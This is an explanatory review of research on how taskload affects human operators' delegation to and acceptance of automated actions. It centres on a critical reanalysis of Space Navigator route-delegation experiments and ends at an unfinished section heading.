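# How Taskload Affects Operators' Acceptance of Automated Actions and Plans

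## What do taskload, delegation and acceptance mean, and how are they measured?

In supervisory control, a person monitors and directs automated processes and steps in when needed. Air traffic controllers, drone operators and missile crews all do some of this work. In *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations*, Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan describe an operator who intermittently sends commands to a computer and receives feedback from it, while the computer stays connected to the process. Because the computer controls the process continuously, one person can supervise many moving objects at once.

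Research has not settled whether operators leave more to the computer as the number of objects increases. According to earlier work cited in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025), some people turn to automation to lighten a heavy load, while others abandon it under pressure because they feel exposed or less in control. Part of the disagreement arises because researchers define being busy and accepting automation differently.

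For example, an operator at a flood-relief centre might watch cargo drones enter at the edge of a screen. Each drone needs a route to a landing site. If the operator hasn't handled a drone after a few seconds, the software draws a route for it, which the operator can keep or replace. The first route is the drone's initial action. The agent response time is how long the software waits before acting on an unhandled drone. Delegation means leaving an action to automation that the operator could have taken, and an override means replacing or changing what the automation has done or proposed. Acceptance means approving an automated suggestion or plan, or following a prompt.

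### Taskload and workload

Taskload is the demand a situation places on the operator, measured here by the number of objects present or their rate of arrival. Workload is the effort the operator experiences in meeting that demand. Experimenters can set taskload in advance, but they have to measure workload, usually by asking the operator.

In *Eye-tracking metrics for estimating workload and characterizing errors in conflict detection*, Navia, Ibáñez-Gijón and colleagues (2025) gave 24 students with no experience of air traffic control either six or twelve simulated aircraft at a time, in airspace of three levels of complexity. The students rated their workload from 1 to 7 every two minutes. After each 16-minute scenario, they also completed the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire whose component ratings add up to a score between 6 and 120. Despite its name, the index measures workload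 in the sense used here. Both sets of ratings rose with traffic.

Workload does not always rise with taskload, because people adapt. The National Research Council's *Flight to the Future* (1997) reports Sperandio's 1971 finding that controllers handled an unexpected rise in traffic by spending less time on each aircraft. Controllers may also drop peripheral tasks or keep aircraft out of their sector. Handing work to automation is another such adaptation, and it makes workload ratings hard to interpret. An operator may report low workload because the software is doing most of the routing. A correlation between workload and acceptance therefore cannot replace an experiment that varies taskload.

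Some researchers measure utilization, which needs no rating. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (2008) defines it as the percentage of time that the operator is actively engaged in a task. Donmez, Nehme and Cummings (2010), in *Modeling Workload Impact in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control*, use it as a substitute for workload. The choice of measure matters because, as Matthews, De Winter and Hancock point out in *What do subjective workload scales really measure?*, ratings do not converge with physiological and performance measures. They question whether a single thing called workload underlies all three.

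### Different ways of making an operator busy

Suppose one drone appears every 4 seconds and stays on screen for 40 seconds. The inter-arrival time, the gap between one appearance and the next, is 4 seconds. The average number present follows from a result in queueing theory that Little and Graves (2008), in *Little's Law*, explain:

objects present = arrival rate × time on screen = (1 ÷ 4 s) × 40 s = 10

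If a drone arrives every 4 seconds and each needs 3 seconds of work, the operator is busy 75% of the time. If one arrives every 2 seconds, the screen holds 20 on average and the work would take 150% of the operator's time. At 3 seconds per drone, the operator can route at most two in three and must delegate the rest to the software or leave them unrouted, whatever they think of the software. An operator who cuts the work to 2 seconds per drone, as Sperandio's controllers might have done, can just about keep up.

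If one drone again arrives every 4 seconds but each stays for 80 seconds, the screen again holds 20 drones, but routing still takes only 75% of the operator's time. Two experiments could therefore both report 20 objects, even though operators were overwhelmed in one and had a quarter of their time to spare in the other. In practice, the spare time would be somewhat less, since every extra drone takes some watching. Poor routes also keep drones in the air longer, so the count partly depends on the operator's behaviour unless the experimenter fixes it beforehand.

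Navia and colleagues fixed the count, whereas *Cardiovascular Biomarkers' Inherent Timescales in Mental Workload Assessment* describes a simulation that varied the arrival rate. Aircraft arrived at 25, 35, 45 or 55 per hour, or from one every 144 seconds to one about every 65. An experiment can also vary count and rate separately. In a missile-control study that Cummings and colleagues summarise, operators supervised 8, 12 or 16 missiles while targets appeared every two or four minutes. Performance dropped at 16 missiles at both target rates.

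Time pressure can rise even while the number of objects stays at one. Olson and Sarter (2001), in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, varied it for 30 Boeing 757 pilots, each flying descents in a single aircraft. A designer can also add concurrent tasks of different kinds. The aviators whom Ranes and colleagues studied had four: monitoring systems, handling communications, tracking a target and managing resources. Simple percentages are less dependable with such mixed tasks, because two tasks that each take a minute may or may not fit into the same minute. The National Research Council notes that a controller can easily talk to a pilot while scanning a radar display, but cannot easily talk while listening to another controller.

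Even objects of the same kind can require different amounts of work. The Transportation Research Board's *Traffic Controller Staffing in the En Route Domain* (2010) reports estimates from a model that the US Federal Aviation Administration uses for staffing. An aircraft entering the sector is estimated to take 17.4 seconds of a controller's time, and keeping a converging pair apart 27.6 seconds. The model adds up such times to give a total, termed "task load", which is closer to the 75% and 150% above than to a count of aircraft. The National Academies committee that reviewed the model preferred this approach to counting aircraft, since those that turn and climb make more work than those cruising straight through. But the committee had serious doubts about the accuracy of the times, many of which are based on expert judgment.

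### Four behaviours and their logs

Studies of acceptance record at least four behaviours. Each has its own denominator, so a percentage in one row of the table below can't be converted into a percentage in another.

| Behaviour | What the software logs | Share to calculate |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving the initial action to automation | Who acted first on each new object | Automated first actions out of all first actions |
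| Approving a proposed plan | Whether the operator chose the recommended plan | Approvals out of proposals |
| Following a prompt | Whether the operator switched automation on after a prompt | Prompts followed out of prompts shown |
| Overriding | Whether the operator changed an automated action or proposal | Changes out of automated actions or proposals |

The first behaviour is a form of delegation, and in the drone scene it requires no action from the operator. Delegation can also be a deliberate act. Ranes and colleagues counted switching automation on without a prompt as delegation, and switching it on after a prompt as compliance, their term for this kind of acceptance. Their prompts appeared when performance dropped below a threshold. Under such a rule, people who are struggling receive more prompts, so the number of acceptances can rise with difficulty even if people accept the same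 share of prompts.

Plan approval is simpler to record. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2023), participants chose an uncrewed vehicle for each of 120 missions. A decision aid presented its recommendation as Plan A and the alternative as Plan B. Participants had 60 seconds to pick one, and choosing Plan A counted as acceptance.

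Someone can delegate heavily and still override often. In *Timing Within Human-Agent Interaction and its Effects on Team Performance*, Goodman, Miller and colleagues (2016) report results from Space Navigator, a tablet game about routing spaceships. In an average game, the automated agent drew about 127 of 150 first routes (about 85%), and players redrew 44 routes. Counting only first routes would miss the control players kept by redrawing. Some redraws may have replaced a player's own routes, so 44 is an upper limit on overrides of the agent.

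"Reliance" is defined less consistently. Ranes and colleagues measured it as the total time automation was switched on, but in their table of recommended measures they describe it as not trying to override the automation, even when it makes mistakes. A pilot who leaves automation on but repeatedly corrects it would score high on the first definition and low on the second.

### What silence counts as

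Under management by consent, the automation acts only after the operator approves. Under management by exception, it acts unless the operator objects in time. Dekker and Woods's *To Intervene or not to Intervene* reproduces a ten-level scale of supervisory control, on which these correspond to levels five and six. The Patriot air-defence missile has a mode for each. In semi-automatic mode, an operator must approve a launch. In automatic mode, according to Cummings and colleagues, the operator has approximately 15 seconds to reject the computer's decision.

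The difference has a large effect on any acceptance rate. Suppose the relief centre's software proposes 20 route changes during a busy spell. The operator approves 9, turns down 3 and never gets to the other 8. Under consent, only the 9 approved changes go ahead, or 45%. Under exception, the 8 unanswered ones go ahead too, for a total of 17, or 85%. If a higher taskload leaves more proposals unanswered, measured acceptance will tend to fall under consent and rise under exception, even if nobody's opinion of the software changes.

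Researchers can separate explicit answers from timeouts, which in this example gives 9 approvals out of 12 answers, or 75%. That figure leaves out the ambiguous timeouts, but it covers only the proposals the operator got round to answering, which may be the easy ones. The initial action in the drone scene raises the same difficulty as a veto period, because an operator who leaves a drone untouched may have decided to let the software handle it or may not have seen it.

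Load may also affect which scheme people want. *Automation Management Strategies: Pilot Preferences and Operational Experiences* surveyed 206 airline pilots, who strongly preferred consent, most often because it kept them in control. High workload, high time pressure and low task importance shifted their preferences towards exception. These are questionnaire answers, and pilots might behave differently in flight.

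### Accepting the right things

Whether a high acceptance rate is good depends on whether the advice was right. Misuse means accepting automated advice that is wrong, and disuse means rejecting advice that is right. Suppose an aid gives 100 recommendations, 90 of them correct. An operator who accepts exactly those 90 has the same 90% acceptance rate as one who accepts 80 of the correct ones and all 10 of the wrong ones, but the second operator has committed 10 cases of misuse and 10 of disuse.

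To tell such operators apart, an experimenter has to know whether each recommendation is right and include some wrong ones. Gegoff and colleagues counted an acceptance as correct only if the participant also judged correctly whether the aid's information was accurate, so agreeing by luck did not count.

### Direct effects and moderation

Taskload could affect acceptance in two ways. It could have a direct effect, raising or lowering acceptance regardless of other variables. Or it could act as a moderator, changing the strength or direction of another variable's effect on acceptance. The obvious variable to consider is the aid's reliability, since people would ideally accept more advice from a more reliable aid. The invented acceptance rates below show each pattern on its own.

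| | Less reliable aid | More reliable aid | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low taskload | 60% | 80% | 70% |
| High taskload, direct effect only | 70% | 90% | 80% |
| High taskload, moderation only | 70% | 70% | 70% |

In the second row, busy operators accept more from both aids, and the 20-point gap between the aids remains. In the third row, busy operators no longer distinguish the better aid from the worse one, which is arguably more worrying. Their average acceptance is unchanged, so a researcher who looked only at averages would report that taskload made no difference. In a regression, the coefficient on taskload measures the direct effect, and the coefficient on taskload multiplied by reliability measures moderation.

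Gegoff and colleagues did find moderation, but by a different variable, the aid's display of its reasoning. Their aid was reliable on either 65% or 90% of missions, and it showed either a moderate or a large amount of its reasoning. Lower reliability led to more disuse, but the fuller display eliminated that increase. It did not reduce the other kind of error, the misuse that came with the more reliable aid.

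Navia and colleagues found that traffic and complexity each directly raised workload ratings. They found no significant interaction between the two, although a small one could easily go undetected in a sample of 24. They could test for an interaction only because they varied both factors together. If researchers raise taskload but give every operator the same aid at the same reliability, they can detect a direct effect on acceptance but not whether taskload changes how people respond to reliability.

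## Do operators hand over more first actions when more objects are on screen?

In Space Navigator, the tablet game that Goodman and colleagues used, players left the largest share of first routes to the automated agent when a moderate number of ships was on screen. They drew more of the first routes themselves when the screen was nearly empty or very crowded. This rise and fall in delegation could appear even if crowding had no effect on players' willingness to delegate, because ships arrived at a fixed rate throughout the experiment and the number on screen depended partly on what players had already done.

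### The game and the experiment

Space Navigator shows four planets of different colours. Spaceships in the same colours enter from the edges of the screen, and the player draws a line with a finger to send each one to its matching planet. The ship follows that line unless the player draws a new one. Small bonuses appear at random places, and no-fly zones move around the screen at set intervals.

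According to Bindewald's *Adaptive Automation Design and Implementation* (2015), players earn 100 points for each landing and 50 for each bonus. They lose 100 points for each ship lost in a collision and 10 for each second in a no-fly zone. Collisions are therefore the mistakes most worth avoiding. When two ships collide, the player loses 200 points and misses the 200 they would have earned by landing both ships, whereas they lose only 30 points for three seconds in a no-fly zone.

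Goodman and colleagues chose the game as a simple stand-in for air defence and some command-and-control work, where operators have little influence over how fast events arrive. Their 36 volunteers, aged 22 to 39, first played five training games without an agent. In each of three sessions, they then played one game without an agent and one with each of three different agents. Every game lasted five minutes, and a new ship appeared every 2 seconds, for a total of 150 ships per game.

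The paper analyses the games played without an agent and those played with the simplest of the three agents. This agent drew a straight line from a ship to its planet once the ship had been on screen for 2 seconds without a route from the player. It ignored other ships, bonuses and no-fly zones, and it never changed an existing route, so any correction was up to the player.

### Players handed over more than the researchers expected

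The averages per game were very different from what Goodman and colleagues expected. They thought players would draw most of the first routes and leave ships to the agent only when too busy to reach them. An agent that flew ships straight through no-fly zones seemed unlikely to earn much trust. Standard deviations are in brackets where the paper gives them.

| Per five-minute game | Without the agent | With the agent |
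|---|---|---|
| First routes drawn by the player | 126.26 (12.58) | 23.19 (24.26) |
| First routes drawn by the agent | none | 126.9 (24.4) |
| Routes redrawn by the player | 21.83 (11.94) | 43.97 (15.55) |
| All routes drawn by the player | 148.09 | 67.16 |
| Score | 5,802 (2,328) | 8,043 (1,574) |

With the agent present, players largely switched from routing ships to supervising the agent's routing. They drew less than a fifth as many first routes as before and twice as many corrections. Even if every correction had replaced one of the agent's routes, about 83 of its 127 routes would have remained unchanged.

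They did not all do so to the same degree. The paper describes the departure from the researchers' expectation as unanimous, but Goodman (2016), in *Understanding Effects of Autonomous Agent Timing on Human-Agent Teams*, a master's thesis on the same experiment, attributes it in its conclusions to "most participants". The thesis's wording fits the numbers better. Nobody can draw fewer than zero routes, so a standard deviation of 24 around a mean of 23 implies a very lopsided spread. Players probably drew almost no first routes in many games and must have drawn more than 45 in some.

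The score rose by 39% with the agent. Goodman and colleagues connect this to the way the work was divided, with the agent drawing routes and the player improving them. But the gain may have come mainly from the agent giving every ship a route. In the games without an agent, about 24 of the 150 ships never received one. If straight lines had brought all 24 to their planets, they would have added about 2,400 points, slightly more than the actual gain of 2,241. Their true contribution was probably smaller, since some straight routes end in collisions and the last ships of a game appear too late to land.

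Bindewald's dissertation reports what appears to be the same experiment, although it gives 35 players and 17 games each where the paper gives 36 and 16. (Five training games and twelve others do make 17.) It also compares the agent with two others, one that imitated the player's own style of drawing and one that picked routes at random from a database of past games. Players shifted from drawing to correcting with all three. Bindewald concluded that the 2-second trigger, not the method of generating routes, had changed how people played. If so, players did not have to come to trust the agent's routes before they would leave ships to it.

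### Did players run out of time?

Goodman and colleagues found the result less puzzling after calculating how long players took to handle each ship. Players needed 2.6 seconds on average to find a ship, select it and draw its route. A new ship arrived every 2 seconds, which was too fast for the average player but not for the agent.

This accounts for some delegation, but nowhere near as much as the players chose. At 2.6 seconds per ship, a player has time for

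300 s ÷ 2.6 s ≈ 115 ships

in a five-minute game, which leaves 35 for the agent. The agent in fact took 127. The players had also done better than 115 when they played alone, with 126 first routes and 22 redraws. By either reckoning, a shortage of time explains between 24 and 35 of the ships left to the agent, and roughly 90 to 100 remain.

The total number of draws supports the same conclusion. Players drew 148 routes in five minutes without the agent (about one every 2 seconds) and 67 with it (about one every 4.5 seconds). If they had used the agent only for routes they had no time to draw, they would have kept drawing at close to the old rate.

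The drop in draws shows that players could have drawn more, but they may not have had much idle time. A player may be fully occupied watching the agent's routes for possible collisions without touching the screen. Goodman and colleagues collected NASA Task Load Index ratings after every game, which might have helped show how busy players were, but the paper doesn't compare the ratings from games with and without the agent.

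The figure of 2.6 seconds is also a problem, because a player who took that long over every route could not have drawn 148 of them in 300 seconds. Elsewhere the paper describes it as the time from a ship's appearance until the player selects it. That reading fits the totals better, because several ships can wait at once and a long wait does not limit how many routes a player can draw. But it suggests a different explanation for the agent's large share. Players may have had enough time overall and still missed the agent's 2-second deadline on many ships.

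A rough calculation gives some idea of how many. The standard deviation that goes with the 2.6 seconds is 3.0 seconds. A spread about as large as the mean is typical of an exponential distribution, in which most waits are short and a few are very long. If the waits followed that distribution, players working alone would have reached

1 − e^(−2 ÷ 2.6) ≈ 54%

of the ships they routed within 2 seconds. That is about 68 ships per game, compared with the 23 that players actually routed first when the agent was present. On these assumptions, players left some 45 ships per game to the agent that they would previously have reached in time. The true number could be higher, since a player with no backlog can get to new ships sooner. Lateness probably explains a good part of the agent's share, then, but players also seem to have held back.

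Goodman's thesis assumes that people who can shed a task will do so as long as their performance does not suffer. Players' scores rose when they left first routes to the agent, so they had little reason to stop. The original expectation was that people delegate because they are overloaded. A player who delegates for convenience may do so as readily with five ships on screen as with fifteen, so the assumption explains a high level of delegation but gives no reason to expect it to change with the number of ships.

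### The curve and its two ends

To see whether delegation did vary, Goodman and colleagues related the share of first routes drawn by the agent to the number of ships on screen. They then fitted a third-order regression, which has the general form

probability that the agent draws the first route = a + bn + cn² + dn³

where n is the number of ships on screen and the other letters stand for constants estimated from the data. The paper calls the resulting curve parabolic. A true parabola has no n³ term and is symmetrical about its peak, whereas a third-order curve can fall more steeply on one side than on the other.

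Players left 85% of ships to the agent overall, so either most ships arrived when a middling number of objects was on screen, or players still left the majority to the agent at the lowest and highest counts. For example, if they left 95% to the agent at middling counts and only 50% at the lowest and highest, fewer than a quarter of the ships could have arrived at those extremes.

Goodman and colleagues offer different explanations for the two ends of the curve. They suggest that with few ships on screen, players "likely had ample time" to draw routes themselves. With many, players seem to have stepped in to prevent collisions, because the agent could not react to neighbouring ships. Both explanations are interpretations of the curve, and the experiment did not test either separately.

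The explanation for the results on crowded screens is plausible because the agent's routes become more dangerous as the screen fills. Five ships make 10 pairs that could collide, and fifteen make 105, so a straight route that ignores traffic may be fine with five ships but dangerous with fifteen. The number of ships therefore changes both how much the player has to attend to and how good the agent's routes are. Players who took back first routes on a crowded screen may have been responding sensibly to a less reliable agent, and being busy may not have directly affected their choices.

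Even so, players did not have to draw first to prevent a collision. They could let the agent draw its line and then replace it, which also takes the player one draw. Drawing first only puts the ship on a safe course up to 2 seconds sooner. That could matter when ships are close together, but then the explanation depends on urgency as well as on the agent's poor routes. Bindewald's comparison also gives reason to doubt the explanation, because players shifted to correcting routes with every agent, including the one that chose at random. But the comparison covers overall play, and players may still have cared about route quality when the screen was full.

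If the fall in delegation at high ship counts is real, it is the most informative part of the curve. The researchers' original expectation implied that players would keep delegating more as ships accumulated. Missed deadlines would also increase delegation, because a player who is busy elsewhere reaches fewer new ships in time. Missed deadlines alone could therefore explain the rise from low to middling counts, but not the fall after it.

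### Other ways to get the same curve

Goodman acknowledges that the experiment was designed to observe how people played with the agent and to supply data for a simulation, not to test the effect of an independent variable. Yet Goodman also treats the curve as validating the assumption that taskload, represented by the number of ships on screen, influences reliance on automation. The data cannot support that conclusion, because nobody assigned players to a number of ships. Whatever made the count high or low may also have affected who drew the first route.

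Time in the game is one such influence. Every game starts with an empty screen. If a ship took 20 seconds to reach its planet, the number of ships on screen would climb to ten over the first 20 seconds and then stay near ten. Many of the low counts would therefore come from the start of the game, when players have no earlier routes to correct and may be keen to start drawing. They might draw the first few routes themselves however many ships were present. Comparing players' choices at low counts early in the game with their choices at low counts later would help separate the effect of time from the effect of ship count.

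Earlier routes also affect the number of ships on screen. The agent's straight lines are the shortest way to a planet, so they clear ships quickly. Players who draw their own routes may keep ships in play longer by sending them on detours, and Bindewald mentions players who directed ships off the screen or created lanes for ships approaching a planet. The screen may therefore be crowded because the player has been drawing routes by hand, whereas the authors' explanation is that crowding affects whether players draw the routes themselves. Each collision also removes at least two ships, which lowers the count just after the player has had trouble.

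Differences between players could produce a convincing curve even if no player responds to the number of ships on screen. For example, two players might each handle 150 ships, with Player A leaving 90% of first routes to the agent at every ship count and Player B leaving 40%. Player B's detours keep the screen full, so more of that player's ships arrive when it is crowded, and the share of first routes left to the agent across both players falls as the ship count rises.

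| Share of first routes left to the agent | Middling count | Crowded screen |
|---|---|---|
| Player A | 126 of 140 (90%) | 9 of 10 (90%) |
| Player B | 36 of 90 (40%) | 24 of 60 (40%) |
| Both together | 162 of 230 (70%) | 33 of 70 (47%) |

In this invented example, neither player responds to crowding, but the combined share falls from 70% to 47% because Player B supplies most of the ships in the right-hand column. The real players also differed widely, and Goodman and colleagues fitted one curve to all of them. Separate curves for each player, or a regression that allowed each player a different baseline, would show whether individuals delegated less as their own screens filled up. The number of ships and players at each end of the curve would also help, because a handful of unusual games could bend a third-order regression considerably where observations are sparse.

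The simulation that Goodman and colleagues built from these data does not settle whether operators hand over more first routes when more objects are on screen. They used IMPRINT, a program that represents a person's work as a network of tasks, and the curve determined whether the simulated player drew a route or kept watching. The simulated games closely matched the real ones. On average, the agent drew 122.4 first routes in the simulation and 126.9 in the experiment, and the scores were 8,053 and 8,043. But the curve came from the same games, so a close match was to be expected. Matching the averages does not test the curve's shape either, since a flat line at about 85% might have matched them just as well. The simulation also missed most of the variation between games. The standard deviation of the agent's first routes was 3.24 in the simulation and 24.4 in the experiment.

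### Leaving a ship to the agent, or failing to reach it

The ship count is also a doubtful measure of how much pressure players were under to draw first routes. A new ship appeared every 2 seconds and the agent, when present, acted after 2 seconds, so only about one ship at a time was waiting for a first route, whether the screen held five ships or fifteen. The additional ships gave players more to watch and more routes to correct. A player who left first routes to the agent on a fuller screen was probably busy with something else rather than behind on new ships.

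An untouched ship is as ambiguous as an untouched drone at the relief centre. The researchers assumed that a ship left alone for 2 seconds meant the player was overwhelmed. Bindewald criticises the design for overlooking this ambiguity and suggests that a count of ships on screen or a measure such as heart rate would have been a better trigger.

The agent's routes appeared instantly and in the same colour as the player's own, and according to Bindewald, players were often unaware that it had drawn one. Some of the 127 automated first routes may therefore have gone to ships that the player had not yet noticed, or that the player believed already had a route. These cases count as delegation but are weak evidence of what the player wanted. In a revised version, the agent's routes had their own colour and appeared one dot at a time, and players found the agent easier to understand.

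The games without an agent could help show whether players chose to leave ships to the agent or reached them too late. For each ship count, a researcher could compare how often the same players reached a new ship within 2 seconds with and without the agent. If the difference were the same at every count, the curve would mostly reflect how quickly people can reach ships on fuller screens. If the difference were larger at middling counts and smaller at high ones, that would be better evidence that players changed how much they chose to delegate.

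This comparison would still rely on ship counts that depended partly on the players' own actions. The arrival rate is easier to control because players cannot change when ships appear. Harris examined it together with the agent's timing in *Variable Timing Effects on Performance and Behavior within Human-Machine Teams*.

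## What changes when objects arrive faster or the automation waits longer?

In Space Navigator, players draw more of the first routes themselves when the agent waits longer before acting. They draw fewer routes per ship when ships arrive faster, but this effect looks small when the agent's response time stays the same. Harris found that the agent's timing significantly affected workload but not performance. Neither measure shows who drew the first route, so experiments that counted routes are more useful here.

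### The simulated player's decision

The simulation that Goodman and colleagues built from the ship-count curve models play as a short loop. The simulated player scans the screen, notes the number of ships, and then either watches or draws a route, with the probabilities set by the curve. If it draws, it picks a ship that has no route or needs a better one, then starts the loop again.

Goodman and colleagues wanted to predict behaviour at other agent response times (delays, for short), but they only had data for a delay of 2 seconds. They assumed that a player would hardly ever reach a ship first if the agent waited 0.1 seconds, and that the agent would hardly ever draw first if it waited 11.6 seconds. These assumptions gave them a straight-line adjustment to the curve. For each extra second of delay, the probability that the agent draws the first route falls by 0.1058:

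probability at delay d = probability at 2 s − 0.1058 × (d − 2)

The result cannot go below 0 or above 1. Suppose the agent draws 85% of first routes at a certain ship count when it waits 2 seconds. If it waits 5.6 seconds, the probability becomes

0.85 − 0.1058 × 3.6 ≈ 0.47

The adjustment moves the whole curve up or down without changing its shape, except where the curve meets the limits of 0 and 1. In the model, a longer delay therefore affects delegation as much for a player with five ships on screen as for one with fifteen.

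Goodman and colleagues ran 100 simulated games at each delay. The simulated players drew between 2% and 20% of first routes when the agent waited 2.6 seconds or less, and between 50% and 95% when it waited 5.6 seconds or more. The simulation also predicted lower scores and higher workload at longer delays.

The predictions about first routes mostly restate the assumption. Even without any simulation, applying the formula to the overall figure of 85% gives players 21% of first routes at 2.6 seconds, 53% at 5.6 seconds and 85% at 8.6 seconds. Goodman and colleagues checked how much their results depended on the figure of 0.1058 by raising and lowering it by 10%. The number of routes that players drew changed by only two or three per game on average, and by eight to ten at a delay of 8.6 seconds. But they had no data to estimate the figure, so it could be off by more than 10%.

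### Twenty players and five delays

Goodman then tested the predictions on 20 people. Ships arrived every 2 seconds, as before, and the agent waited 0.1, 2.6, 5.6, 8.6 or 11.6 seconds. Each person played three five-minute games in a row at each delay, and the order of the delays varied between players. The middle column below shows the results of applying the formula to the overall 85%.

| Agent response time | Agent's expected share of first routes | Result |
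|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 100% | The agent drew them all |
| 2.6 s | 79% | The agent drew 86% |
| 5.6 s | 47% | Players drew slightly more than the agent |
| 8.6 s | 15% | Players drew almost all |
| 11.6 s | 0% | Players drew almost all |

Nobody can find a ship and draw its route in a tenth of a second, so the agent's 100% share at the shortest delay is no evidence of what players wanted. The result at 2.6 seconds is more informative. If waiting times follow the exponential distribution assumed earlier, people playing at their unaided pace would reach

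1 − e^(−2.6 ÷ 2.6) ≈ 63%

of the ships they routed before the agent did. That is about 80 ships per game. The players in this test drew only about 21 first routes on average, so most of them were leaving ships that they could have reached in time.

A minority of players preferred to do without the agent. At 2.6 seconds, they drew 75 first routes on average and the agent drew 74. Roughly the same split would result if these players drew as fast as they could and the agent drew the rest, so it may not reflect a choice to share the work evenly. Without this minority, the agent's average rises from 128 first routes to 139, or 93% of the total. Goodman does not give the size of the group, but the agent's three averages imply that it was three or four of the 20 players.

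At 5.6 seconds, the players together drew slightly more than half of the first routes, or somewhat over 75. By the same calculation, people playing at their unaided pace would have reached about 111 ships before the agent. The players were still holding back, but much less than at 2.6 seconds.

Leaving ships to a slower agent is riskier because more of them drift without a route. If a player leaves every ship to the agent, the average number waiting is

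ships waiting = agent response time ÷ inter-arrival time

When a ship arrives every 2 seconds, an average of 1.3 ships are waiting if the agent's delay is 2.6 seconds, and nearly six if it is 11.6 seconds. Some may collide or leave the screen before the agent acts. Goodman similarly suggests that players stopped waiting because they recognised that waiting would lose them points.

Players could also accept or change the agent's routes. At the shortest delay, the agent drew every first route, so all of the players' touches were corrections. They touched the screen about once every 6 seconds, or 50 times per game. Even if each touch changed a different ship's route, players left about 100 of the agent's 150 routes alone. At longer delays, players redrew fewer of the agent's routes, but the agent also drew fewer, so the drop does not mean that players became more willing to accept them.

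Average scores fell by 247 points for each extra second of delay up to 8.6 seconds, about 2,100 points in total, and then levelled off. This conflicts with Harris's result. Even the players who preferred to work without the agent got their two highest scores when it waited 0.1 and 2.6 seconds, so their reluctance to delegate evidently did not come from doing better alone.

Although ships kept arriving at the same rate, workload ratings rose as the automation's delay increased from 0.1 to 5.6 seconds, probably because players were doing more of the routing themselves.

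Practice may have mattered too. Players drew 10 to 15 more first routes per game in the first two blocks of games than in the last three. The difference was not statistically significant, but it suggests that people leave more to the agent as they get used to it.

The simulation's predictions of who drew first closely matched the averages at the five delays, with an R² of about 0.99. That figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because almost any model would predict that the agent draws nearly everything at a delay of 0.1 seconds and very little at 11.6. The near-even split at 5.6 seconds is a better test, and the simulation predicted that too. But the match supports only the assumed effect of delay, not the ship-count curve.

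### What the simulation predicts for slower arrivals

Goodman's thesis also graphs the simulation's predictions of players' share of first routes at different arrival rates and delays. No people played these games. Goodman ran each combination of inter-arrival time (3, 4 or 6 seconds) and delay (2.6, 5.6 or 8.6 seconds) ten times. The simulated players drew a larger share of first routes as arrivals slowed, although the increase levelled off at the longest delay.

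The ship-count curve makes this result almost inevitable. If each ship stays on screen for 20 seconds, the average number present falls from ten to about three when the inter-arrival time rises from 2 to 6 seconds. The curve shows that players draw more first routes when few ships are present, so the simulated players do too. The predictions provide no test of the fall in delegation on crowded screens because they don't include arrivals faster than one every 2 seconds.

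The simulation also predicted that the best delay would depend on the arrival rate. A fast agent produced the highest scores when ships arrived every 2 seconds, but an agent that waited 8.6 seconds did best when they arrived every 4 seconds. Goodman warns that the model probably underestimates scores at slow rates, since its probabilities come from players who were struggling to keep up.

### Faster arrivals, fewer draws per ship

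In *Assessing Artificial Agent Response Time Effects on Human-Agent Teams*, Canzonetta (2019) had fourteen people play Space Navigator with nine combinations of inter-arrival time and agent response time. They played each combination twice, in 105-second games, and rated their workload after every game.

Canzonetta chose combinations in which the delay ranged from half to twice the time between arrivals, so by the formula above, a player who left everything to the agent would have had between half a ship and two ships waiting. Schneider and colleagues had studied this ratio in 2018, with arrivals every 2 to 4 seconds and delays of 2.6 to 8.6 seconds. According to Canzonetta's summary, they found that workload fell as arrivals slowed and that players did more when the agent waited longer.

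The correlations below come from the average results for each of the nine combinations. Canzonetta expressed scores as a percentage of the maximum possible, because games with faster arrivals had more ships.

| | Score | Draws per ship | Draws per second | Workload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer inter-arrival time | 0.92 | 0.64 | −0.80 | −0.96 |
| Longer agent response time | 0.00 | 0.85 | 0.40 | 0.00 |

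When ships arrived faster, players drew fewer routes per ship but more routes per second. The two results are compatible because

draws per second = draws per ship ÷ inter-arrival time

For example, a player might draw 0.9 routes per ship when ships arrive every 3.4 seconds and 0.6 when they arrive every 1.8 seconds. The player then draws a third fewer routes per ship, but routes per second rise from 0.26 to 0.33 because ships arrive almost twice as often. The player is working faster but handling a smaller share of the traffic.

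Draws per ship is a poor measure of delegation because it counts both first routes and redraws. Suppose 100 ships arrive. One player draws first routes for 50, leaves the rest to the agent and corrects nothing. Another leaves all 100 to the agent and then redraws 50 routes. Both have drawn 0.5 routes per ship, although the first player delegated half of the initial routes and the second delegated all of them. If fast arrivals lead players to delegate more and also to correct more, draws per ship may hardly change.

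The thesis misreports two of these results. One chapter states that workload increased with inter-arrival time, but the correlation of −0.96 means that workload fell as arrivals slowed. The text also gives p = 0.0642 for the correlation of −0.80 for draws per second, but that p-value belongs to the correlation of 0.64 for draws per ship. With nine data points, a correlation of 0.64 gives a p-value of about 0.06, and one of −0.80 gives about 0.01. The evidence from these averages that players drew fewer routes per ship when arrivals were faster is therefore weaker than the evidence that they drew more per second.

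Part of the correlation between inter-arrival time and draws per ship may also come from the delay. The squares of the two variables' correlations with draws per ship add up to 0.64² + 0.85² ≈ 1.13, but the sum could not exceed 1 if inter-arrival time and delay were unrelated across the nine combinations. Slower arrivals must have tended to come with longer delays, which would also have encouraged players to draw.

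A regression can separate the effects of inter-arrival time and delay, and Canzonetta fitted one to all 252 games, starting with squared and cubed terms and removing those that were not significant. For draws per ship, only the linear terms for the two variables remained. Players drew more per ship when ships arrived more slowly and when the agent waited longer, and the effect of inter-arrival time was significant (p = 0.006). Together, the two variables explained only 11.5% of the variation between games.

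This experiment did not reproduce the ship-count curve, because draws per ship did not rise again at the fastest arrivals, but it does not rule the curve out. Redraws could have hidden a bend in the share of first routes, and the range of arrival rates was narrow. Canzonetta sampled on both sides of 2.6 seconds, but earlier studies had found that performance changed little beyond 3.4 seconds, which limited the slow end. If ships stay on screen for 20 seconds, there would be about eleven on screen on average with arrivals every 1.8 seconds and about six with arrivals every 3.4 seconds. Those counts could easily lie on one side of the curve's peak.

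Canzonetta found no correlation between delay and workload, which also differs from Goodman's result. Goodman's longest delay could leave nearly six ships waiting, while Canzonetta's combinations left at most two. Waiting for the agent may add little to workload until several ships are drifting at once.

### An agent that adjusts its delay

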